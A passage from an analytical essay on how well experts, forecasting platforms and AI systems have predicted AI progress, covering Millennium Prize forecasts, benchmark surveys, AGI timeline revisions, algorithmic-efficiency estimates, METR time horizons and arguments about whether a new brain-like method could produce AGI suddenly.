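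The panel's question is still open because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute says so. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians, so the Navier–Stokes solution can't settle the question before September 2028. The process took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture. A similar delay would make "no" the correct answer for 2030, even though AI solved the problem in 2026.

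Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who helps run the panel, had read the rules and gave just a 2% chance for 2027. He will almost certainly be right because of those rules, regardless of what AI can do. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, well above the panel's forecasts.

If the experts allowed for the two-year wait, their median forecast of 20% by 2030 meant a 20% chance of a published solution by the end of 2028. Spread evenly over the three and a half years from mid-2025, this gives about a 7% chance of one by September 2026. If they ignored the wait, the chance was nearer 5%. A solution by then should have surprised the median expert, but it is hardly proof that the forecast was wrong. Forecasters on Metaculus were in roughly the same position. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035, though only 17 people had taken part and the question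 required AI to work independently.

Mayland's forecast was higher than most, partly because of a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. At the beginning of 2025, Hassabis said his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem, and later press reports suggested it was Navier–Stokes. A competitor solved it about 20 months after his remark. An insider had given a good date and the press had named the right problem, but neither had said how it would be solved. Executives of AI companies also make many bold predictions, and Mayland had to judge whether this was a serious one. A prediction picked out after it proved nearly right is weak evidence of how far to trust the next one.

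The panel has also underestimated progress on nearer-term questions. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented on that page that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, and that earlier models had together already solved three, which makes the miss look smaller. In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a task AI would be able to complete reliably by the end of the year, known as its time horizon, and AI had nearly reached that length before the survey closed.

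Some of the panel's numbers will be hard to score. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of panelists would later pick each description as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked for a share of panelists, not a probability. Someone certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and someone just guessing would both answer 23%. After readers objected, the institute corrected its paper and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

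### Errors in both directions

Forecasters have not always been too cautious about AI. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, analyzed a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. These are some of the results:

| Measure | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
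| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

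The median forecaster was almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench, and clearly too low on Cybench. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but later corrected the result from 66.3% to 72.6%. The forecasters also thought OpenAI would probably not raise its rating for the risk that its models could help people make biological and similar weapons, but it did.

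The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, which was almost twice what forecasters predicted. This was partly because they started from an out-of-date figure, but many of those who explained their reasoning also assumed revenue would grow two- or threefold a year, and it grew nearly fivefold. Forecasters also expected the public to become far more worried about technology than it did. They were better at predicting what models could do than how that would affect the world, which is a real limitation for anyone forecasting the consequences of a breakthrough.

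The respondents were not a typical sample. Epoch AI says most of them heard of the survey through an AI newsletter or social media, and half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected such machines after 2030 scored about as well on benchmarks as those who expected them sooner, so the group's good scores don't seem to be due to enthusiasm in a year of fast progress. Much as in the 2022 tournament, a person's forecasts of the next year's benchmarks seem to be little guide to whether their AGI date is right.

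The timing of the survey probably helped more. While it was open, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The forecasters could see that reasoning training worked and could expect more of it over the year they were forecasting. In 2022, forecasters had to look three years ahead, and the method that mattered most on the olympiad had not yet appeared. The difference between the two records suggests that people forecast fairly well when progress comes from a known method and badly when it comes from a new one, but it doesn't establish this, because the horizons, questions and forecasters also differed.

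More recent forecasts have again been too low. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits predictions from mid-January of that year. By early March, the prediction about the length of software tasks already looked too conservative. Later in the spring and summer, AI proved a series of theorems, which cast doubt on the prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal.

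### How AGI timelines have moved

Nobody can score a timeline for AGI until AGI arrives, but one can check how a group's forecasts change. Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly surveyed AI researchers about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date for a 50% chance of such machines moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date for the full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The researchers in the 2023 survey also gave a 10% chance of such machines by 2027, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*.

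Sarma and colleagues report that the median Metaculus forecast for AGI shifted even more, from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though Metaculus's questions set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's model, which compares the compute available for training with estimates of what the human brain uses, gave a median of around 2050. Versions with newer data give dates around 2030.

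Forecasters should revise their estimates when they see new evidence, but nearly all of these revisions have been toward earlier dates. If a forecast already takes account of everything foreseeable, new evidence should be as likely to move it later as earlier. Otherwise, forecasters could improve it now by moving it in the direction they expect it to go. A long run of revisions toward earlier dates therefore suggests that the old forecasts were too late, or that forecasters were slow to respond to evidence. It can't show that today's dates are still too late, because forecasters may have fully corrected the error or overcorrected. Some forecasters have already moved their dates later, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and in late 2025 moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030.

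A single median date also leaves out important information. The expert panel's median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI arrives by 2100, and the median expert gave only an 80% chance of that. On the same assumption, the panel's other medians were a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A planner who wants the year by which AGI is as likely as not should therefore use a date in the late 2050s.

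In April 2026 Sarma and colleagues at RAND rated six signals that people use to judge whether AGI is getting closer. They rated investment, growth in compute, and the general movement toward earlier AGI dates high; the continuation of scaling laws medium; and specific AGI dates and forecasts of economic effects low. Language models drafted most of the RAND text, and researchers checked and revised it, so the studies behind the ratings matter more than usual. The compute rating draws on Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán's 2024 estimate that the compute used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. The rating for specific dates draws partly on Armstrong and Sotala's flawed comparison of experts with everyone else.

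The ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, and RAND states that they do not measure predictive accuracy. Independence is doubtful for the shift in timelines, because surveyed researchers, Metaculus users and people who build models of AI progress read the same news and often one another's forecasts. Their agreement therefore partly reflects shared information rather than separate judgments. RAND also warns that shared social networks can lead forecasters to make the same errors.

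A more basic gap in the list is that none of the six signals would reveal a breakthrough based on a different method until it had already changed a forecast or a budget. Compute, investment and scaling laws all track the resources going into today's methods or the returns from them.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have recently become about as good as the best people at forecasting ordinary events. In mid-2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that the best models might match the average person on a forecasting site but were worse than superforecasters. Metaculus has run regular contests between bots and professionals. In an early one described by Wilson and Bash, 34 bot makers competed on 424 questions, and ten professionals answered 100 of them for comparison. In the spring of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points per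 question on Metaculus's scale. On questions from May to August 2026, their lead had fallen to 0.26 points, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

Some of the improvement comes from the models and some from how people use them. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, estimates that good supporting software improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In the fall of 2025, 86% of the winning bots combined several forecasts, a method that also helped the human forecasters in 2022.

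If AI could forecast science as well as it forecasts elections or prices, it might help people anticipate breakthroughs, but the results of the largest test so far were discouraging. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the test, called CUSP, which turned 4,760 scientific advances in eight fields, from January 2024 to March 2026, into 17,429 questions of four kinds. A model had to say whether an advance would happen by a given date, choose which of four approaches would achieve it, propose an approach of its own, and predict the month in which the result would become public.

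In one example, researchers reported in December 2025 that a certain kind of drug made morphine and fentanyl relieve pain better in mice without worsening their side effects on breathing and the heart. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predicted that this would not happen by then, chose the wrong one of four possible approaches, and gave November 2029 as the expected date.

GPT-5.4 was better at choosing the right approach to an advance than at predicting whether the advance would happen. On advances published after its training data ended, it picked the right approach 79% of the time, against 25% for guessing. But all six models scored close to 50% on whether an advance would happen, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%. All six also predicted dates that were too late on average, by about five months for Meta's Llama 3.3, nine and a half months for GPT-5.4 and three years for the older GPT-4o.

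The models were also much weaker when they had to come up with an approach themselves. Their proposals were often feasible, but even the best-scoring model, GPT-5.4, averaged only 3.3 out of 10 for how closely its proposals matched what researchers had done. In a multiple-choice question, the person who writes the options has already described the discovery, like MacIntyre's forecaster explaining the wheel. Recognizing a good idea among four can help a funder choose between existing proposals, but it doesn't help anyone anticipate a breakthrough that nobody has proposed yet.

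### How much CUSP shows

Some of these results measure forecasting ability less well than they seem to. When asked whether particular advances would happen, GPT-5.4 scored 49% on those from after its training data ended and 50% on earlier ones. It may well have read about the earlier ones, so if its only weakness were predicting the future, it should have scored much higher on them. Many of the questions were probably too narrow, because the false version of a claim often differed from the true one in a detail that even a well-informed reader would struggle to judge.

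A simpler explanation for at least some of the lateness is that Wu and colleagues could include only advances that had happened by March 2026. Any test limited to advances that have already happened will make careful forecasts look too late. If each of a large group of advances took three years on average, with waiting times following the same constant-rate pattern as before, a perfect forecaster would give a median wait of about 25 months. But the advances that happened within a year would have an average wait of under six months, so a test that included only those would make the perfect forecaster appear about 19 months too late.

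Wu and colleagues also asked a few questions about the future, which avoid this problem. In April 2026 the best score on a computer-use benchmark was 79.6%, and they asked the models when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than every model had predicted. That is better evidence that the models are too cautious, but it is a single example.

Wu and colleagues gave people and GPT-4o the same background material on 100 advances in AI and asked whether each would happen. People were right 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. However, many of the advances were already public, and although participants had to skip any they recognized, some may have half-remembered others. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026, and newer models have since overtaken all six in the main test. Given how quickly bots caught up on Metaculus, the results could already be out of date.

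Wu and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the same limits apply to whole fields or scientific paradigms. An advance in CUSP is typically one published paper or one new benchmark record, a much smaller advance than the transformer.

### Predicting which research will succeed

Training a model specifically to judge research ideas seems to improve its forecasts of which will succeed. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of ideas from published papers, mostly about language processing, and asked models which idea in each pair had scored higher on a given benchmark. A small model trained on such pairs was right 77% of the time, compared with 61% for the much larger GPT-5. Companies that can afford to test only a few ideas could use a model like this to choose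 which ones, and that might make breakthroughs come sooner. But the study covered only existing ideas and benchmarks. A new paradigm may do badly on existing benchmarks at first, or be good at something no benchmark yet measures.

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the recent papers on each of 52 machine learning topics and asked for five ideas that researchers would pursue over roughly the next three months. Another model then judged whether any later paper matched. When the recent papers were condensed into one paragraph, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had at least one match 76% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, did 95% of the time.

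Li and colleagues found that the weaker model's ideas were broader, and broad ideas are easier to match. They could not tell how much of its lead this explained, but it would be odd if the weaker model understood the future of research better. Human forecasters, too, are less likely to be right when they are more specific. A matched idea could also be a small continuation of existing work, so a high score doesn't show that the model foresaw anything new.

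Some evidence suggests that AI models are particularly weak at predicting what will be new in research. In the PreScience test, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Chicago had models simulate 12 months of AI research, including who would work together, what they would build on and what they would contribute. The simulated papers were less varied and less novel than the real ones, according to the University of Chicago. A forecast made this way would probably miss unusual papers, and a paradigm shift is likely to start with one of those.

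### Scoring a breakthrough nobody has named

Every question in these contests was about a specific outcome, such as a score, a medal or a solved problem, not the method used to reach it. A good record is therefore some evidence that a forecaster allows enough room for new ideas, provided the period was long enough for new ideas to matter. It isn't evidence that the forecaster could predict what those ideas would be.

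The most useful check is how often results fall outside the range a forecaster thought nearly certain to contain them. For the Hypermind forecasters, three of the four results on MATH and MMLU in the first two years did. Steinhardt thinks most beginners underestimate how wide a 95% range has to be and that practice helps. That seems right, and practice is an easier remedy than trying to guess the next invention.

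Forecasting platforms could also ask whether a paradigm shift will happen without specifying what would replace the transformer. They might ask, for instance, whether the model with the top score on some benchmark at the end of 2030 will still use attention. Resolving the question would depend on companies revealing how their models work, which they often keep secret.

Even with a well-written question, it would take a long time to tell good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose one forecaster gives a paradigm shift a 5% chance each year and another gives it 10%. The probability of ten years without one would be 60% if the first is right and 35% if the second is, so a decade without a shift would be only slight evidence for the first forecast. Asking the same question about many branches of AI at once would build a record faster, but somebody would have to decide whether a new method in, say,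 robot control is a fair guide to the chance of one in language models.

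## How much AI progress has come from breakthroughs

Researchers estimate how much AI progress came from better methods by separating out the gains from more compute. Their results suggest that most new methods helped a little and a very few, above all the transformer, helped enormously. Charts of AI capabilities look smoother than this uneven pattern would suggest, partly because the gains from the biggest ideas grew gradually as companies added compute.

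### Dividing progress between compute and methods

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less compute to reach the same performance. Suppose one developer needs 900 units of compute to reach a certain score in 2022, and another needs 100 units in 2024. Efficiency has risen ninefold in two years, or threefold a year. If the largest training runs also use four times as much compute each year, then their effective compute, which is what researchers call compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, grows 3 × 4 = 12-fold a year. Because the two gains multiply, each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. Better methods therefore account for ln 3 / ln 12 = 44% of the growth, and more compute accounts for 56%.

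The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8.4 months. Their 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold gain in efficiency per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a similar estimate for image recognition, with compute needs halving every nine months, but the interval is even wider.

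Researchers make these estimates by working out how much improvement compute can explain and attributing the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists measure productivity, as the growth that capital and labor do not explain. Any error in the formula therefore ends up in the estimate. Anson Ho accepts, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that his model wrongly assumed all developers had equally good methods at any one time. According to the critic Parker Whitfill, correcting this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times lower. Ho's best guess, which also covers the later stages of training, is that efficiency now improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

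### The transformer's share

Ho and colleagues' rate implies an efficiency gain of about 22,000 times over the period they studied. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace that gain to particular ideas. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its components with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the move to the transformer, gave a gain of 7.9 times, although multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. Including published estimates for changes they didn't test, such as better data, raised the total to about 76 times, still nearly 300 times smaller than the gain they were trying to explain.

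Most of the missing gain appears only at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of several sizes alongside LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading language networks before the transformer. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy standard of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

This happens because the transformer's errors fall faster as compute grows. Suppose the avoidable part of the error falls in proportion to *C*^(−*a*) for the old network and *C*^(−*b*) for the new one, where *C* is compute and *b* is larger than *a*. The factor by which the new network saves compute is then proportional to

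*C*^(1 − *a*/*b*),

where *C* is now the compute the old network would have needed. For example, let *a*/*b* be two thirds, and suppose the two networks are equally good at one unit of compute. A result that takes the old network 1,000 units takes the new one 100, a tenfold saving. A result that takes the old network 1,000,000 units takes the new one 10,000, a hundredfold saving. The saving has grown tenfold although nobody has discovered anything new.

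Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute of leading models in 2023, which gave these gains over an LSTM:

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total, by logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

The second row is a correction to earlier advice about how to use extra compute. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to put most of it into bigger models. In 2022, a DeepMind team showed that developers should increase model size and the amount of training text in equal proportion.

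The three gains multiply to about 3,400, still about 6.5 times less than Ho and colleagues' figure. The exact numbers are uncertain because the largest LSTM experiments used about 100,000 times less compute than a leading model of 2023, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate very far. An earlier version of their paper gave a total of 6,930. The main conclusion is more robust, since the two largest changes still made up most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction.

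If they are right, efficiency can keep rising for years without new ideas. Mixture of experts, one of the more recent improvements, runs only part of the network for each word and saves about half the compute at any scale. If a company trained ever larger models of this kind and never changed the design, their efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but would stay at twice that of an ordinary transformer. So a steady rise in measured efficiency is weak evidence that researchers are making discoveries at a steady rate.

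This also means that researchers may not recognize a big idea when they first test it. A method that improves faster with scale can look only slightly better on a small model, or even worse, and they would have to pay for a large training run to learn how good it is.

### Better data and bigger runs

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better data. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), pointing out that the training data for the newer model Qwen3 included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while the data for the older Llama 2 was mostly random web pages. A newer model can get a better score from the same compute partly because its training data is closer to the test.

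Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using different combinations of published model designs and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Together they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is well below Ho and colleagues' estimate.

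This is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' result, because the oldest design in Patel and Han's experiment was GPT-2, which was already a transformer. Together, the two studies suggest that one very large change in design came in 2017 and that improvements since then have been smaller and come mostly from data. Filtering web pages more carefully is a clear case of incremental progress. But small models benefit more from carefully chosen data than large ones do, so data may matter less for the leading models.

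Patel and Han also warn against concluding that design mattered little. Much design work went into stopping large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory. Such work may save no compute at a given size, but without it companies could not have used the extra compute.

The same problem affects any split between compute and ideas. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes the progress of leading models to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in compute and only a 7.5-fold gain from methods that all developers share. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about four fifths of the combined gain. But if an invention lets a company train on 100 times as many chips, this split credits the benefit to compute. The paper also found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, so a company's private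 methods can matter more than the shared ones.

### METR's time horizons

If breakthroughs matter a great deal, they might show up as sudden jumps in what AI can do. The most closely watched trend is in the time horizon, a measure that Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs an AI system on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of how the system's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour.

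METR first found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a bit more than threefold growth a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, and found horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

Some of that difference may come from the choice of tasks. When METR revised its tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because older models scored lower on the new set and newer ones scored higher. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. That is already shorter than 3.6 months, so the November figure isn't evidence that progress sped up again during 2026. Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people matters less. In *Robustness check of METR's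 time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied those times in several ways, which changed the doubling time by at most 10% but the horizons by up to a factor of 2.3.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), written for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt calculated that the trend's doubling time had been about 135 days so far that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Progress had sped up, but without any very large jumps, even though companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and trained several models much bigger than GPT-4. He thought the data were also consistent with a one-time increase when OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, followed by a return to roughly the old pace.

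Greenblatt expected doubling times of around 170 days for the next two years. He thought AI would most likely need a fairly large breakthrough that broke the trend to fully automate AI research before 2028. METR's November figure is about 110 days, so progress has been considerably faster than he expected.

Benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, in OpenAI's internal data, AI handles much shorter tasks on real research, and that the length of those tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This is a good reason not to treat a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of real work, and it suggests that any new methods behind METR's trend may have had less effect than the trend implies.

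### Whether reasoning models changed the slope

Reasoning training is the best recent test of whether a breakthrough changes the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models. On three of the measures, including METR's time horizon, progress had clearly sped up since 2023. The best description was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

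Progress did not accelerate on WeirdML, a benchmark of coding problems. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of work. The three measures that did show acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming tasks, where computers can check the answers. So reasoning training probably did speed up progress, but mainly on the kinds of task it suits.

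It is harder to say how much of the change came from the idea itself, because companies began using more reinforcement learning, longer chains of reasoning and more compute per answer within the same few months. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted in early 2026 that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute. Spending on a new stage of training can grow quickly while it is small, but eventually only as fast as the total budget. METR's November figure shows no slowdown so far.

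Progress can also speed up without a new method, if AI systems do more of the research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Outsiders can't properly check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

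The shape of the curve depends on which models are included. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could fit a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that this explanation fails once unreleased models are added. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, credits much of the recent gain to conventional software around the models, such as code interpreters, and notes that Mythos was not far off trend on a broader index. His attribution is a guess, but he is right that METR's graph cannot show how developers made their improvements.

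Measurement error can also obscure large jumps. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. The top of that range is nearly four doublings above the bottom, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that distinguishing a big leap from a small one also requires a scale on which every step represents the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists. On METR's usual graph, going from one minute to two is the same size of step as going from 10 hours to 20.

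### What a smooth curve can hide

A smooth curve of progress could mean that single ideas matter little. In 2013, Katja Grace compared progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and other areas, and found that better algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quotes her conclusion that the improvements tended to be incremental, forming a fairly smooth curve over the years. On this view, if nobody had invented the transformer in 2017, another design would soon have performed nearly as well, and growing compute would have accounted for most of the remaining progress.

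The curve could also be the sum of many individually unpredictable ideas, and it would flatten if new ideas stopped coming. People inside AI companies often seem to think this way. The investor Paul Graham, quoted in *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*, noticed that they believe AGI needs several new discoveries and expect them to arrive, "based on the past rate".

These two explanations predict the same curve as long as compute and ideas both keep coming, so watching the curve continue won't show which is right. To separate them, a company could hold ideas fixed by training a model with the methods of 2023 and the compute of 2026, then measure how far it falls below the trend. The larger the gap, the more the trend depends on a continuing supply of new ideas.

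In small-scale experiments, Gundlach and colleagues removed four of the main design changes made to the transformer since 2017 and found that it still improved with compute at almost the same rate. Without the transformer, a developer in 2023 would have needed 352 times as much compute to get the same performance, which is about four years of growth at the usual pace. Most ideas other than the transformer have therefore mattered little for training text predictors. The experiments did not cover reinforcement learning, which has produced many of the gains since 2024.

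A slowdown in compute growth would be another test. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggested that growth in training compute might slow by about 2029 as investment or chip factories reach their limits, and that AI progress might slow two or three years later. If efficiency kept rising quickly while compute stayed flat, the gains would have to come from new ideas. If efficiency gains slowed too, much of the earlier improvement probably came from using more compute on old ideas.

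Neither explanation rules out a sudden jump in the future. If single ideas have mattered little on METR's graph, that may be because the graph begins with GPT-2 in 2019, and the models that set its trend have been transformers ever since. The graph therefore cannot show how replacing the transformer would affect the trend, and the lack of a replacement in those seven years is only slight evidence that none is coming.

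If the curve is instead the sum of many ideas' effects, it is smooth only if no single effect is too large. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates suggest that one idea contributed more than all the others combined. Alexander pointed out that companies have already scaled up, so a new idea of that size could have a much more sudden effect than the transformer did if it ran well on today's chips.

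## Could AGI come from a method not yet invented?

A discovery as big as the transformer could matter to AGI in two ways. It may be necessary, because today's methods will fall short however far companies extend them. Or it may lead to AGI sooner than today's methods would have. Most arguments about AGI concern whether LLMs are enough, which leaves out the second possibility. A government that was sure LLMs would lead to AGI by 2035 could still be unprepared if a different method produced it in 2030.

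Hardly anyone disputes that some other method would produce AGI, because human brains learn without reading trillions of words. People disagree about how soon somebody will find one, how much compute it will need, and how much warning there will be.

### Byrnes's argument from the brain

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, argues in detail in *Foom and Doom 1* (2025) that a new method could reach AGI suddenly and with relatively little compute. He starts from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which has about 100 million repeating units. He thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The design has to fit into the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors had needed on the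 savannah. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has found yet. He thinks LLMs lack this core and compensate with huge amounts of compute and engineering.

He expects the missing method to need very little computing power or further research. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level system, with less than a thousandth of the compute that went into training LLMs in 2022. Once the method did anything clearly relevant to AGI, he thinks 0 to 30 person-years of further work would take it to superintelligence, AI that is much better than people at nearly everything. He says *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same step. He expects the method to go from seeming irrelevant to reaching superintelligence in at most two years, and possibly in no time at all. Tens of thousands of groups could afford this work, and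 a government that monitored only the biggest data centers would not notice them.

Byrnes expects little warning because a brain-like method would not learn the way LLMs do. LLMs became useful early by imitating human text. A brain-like system would start from nothing, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such programs to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but getting them far beyond it took little more. While a brain-like system was still improving, LLMs would outperform it at most things people pay for, so it would attract little money or attention.

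The brain shows that a general learner can run on about 20 watts, but it is much weaker evidence that people will soon work out how. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes of data. This loosely limits how complicated the design can be, but the code for training an LLM is far shorter and still took decades to arrive at. Neuroscientists have also studied the cortex for decades, and Byrnes himself notes that they have dozens of conflicting theories and no simulation that does anything impressive.

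Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive in a sudden breakthrough that could have come many years earlier. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat. He also compares the missing method to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859 that nobody had proved despite a $1 million prize. An AI-assisted proof finally came in November 2026. The long wait fits his point that a discovery can take a very long time even when people badly want it. But the mathematical results of 2026 make it much harder to assume, as he did, that LLMs will remain an ordinary research tool, comparable to a search engine, and will not find the new method themselves.

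### Large experiments and gradual improvement

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied in the comments that the first versions of a new method would work badly and might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain to match top experts. Companies with large clusters could supply that much, so he expects one of them to automate big parts of AI research with the method more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. These companies could also combine the method with LLMs. Its effects would then show up as faster progress on existing trends, and governments would have some warning.

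Greenblatt used Go to estimate how quickly such a system would improve. Each tenfold increase in compute raised AlphaZero's skill by perhaps two to four standard deviations on the scale of human players. Going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would therefore take roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute. A company with idle data centers could probably supply that quickly, but a group already using all its graphics cards could not. So even if Byrnes is right about the method, the speed of the last step may depend on how much spare compute the developer has.

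Byrnes answered by comparing LLMs to the Go programs that came before DeepMind's, and the new method to DeepMind's program. Greenblatt pointed out that, under this analogy, LLMs would automate a large share of human work before the new method overtook them, a scenario very different from a small group surprising an unprepared world.

Other commenters argued about whether part of a brain-like method would be useful on its own. One reasoned that evolution improves things in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have helped by itself. Another replied that someone who takes a steam engine apart and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. A third, who had modeled a deeper part of the brain, suspected that LLMs mainly lack something like those deeper regions and that AGI will look like "some extra stuff stapled to an LLM". Byrnes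 thinks the cortex is what matters and that mixing in imitation would hold a brain-like learner back. None of them has a working example, so they disagree on the basis of intuition.

The transformer supports part of each view. A small team invented it and trained its largest model on eight graphics chips in three and a half days. But its advantage over older networks grew with compute, and turning it into ChatGPT required companies with far more chips. A small group could quite plausibly find the next method too. There is much less evidence that the same group could then develop it into AGI on cheap hardware, because that claim rests on Byrnes's reading of how the brain computes.

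### Several missing ideas

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another AI safety researcher, also thinks that LLMs lack something essential, but he expects several missing ideas where Byrnes expects one core. *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 exchange between Benson-Tilsen and the researcher Abram Demski, sets out his reasons:

1. A very strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas.
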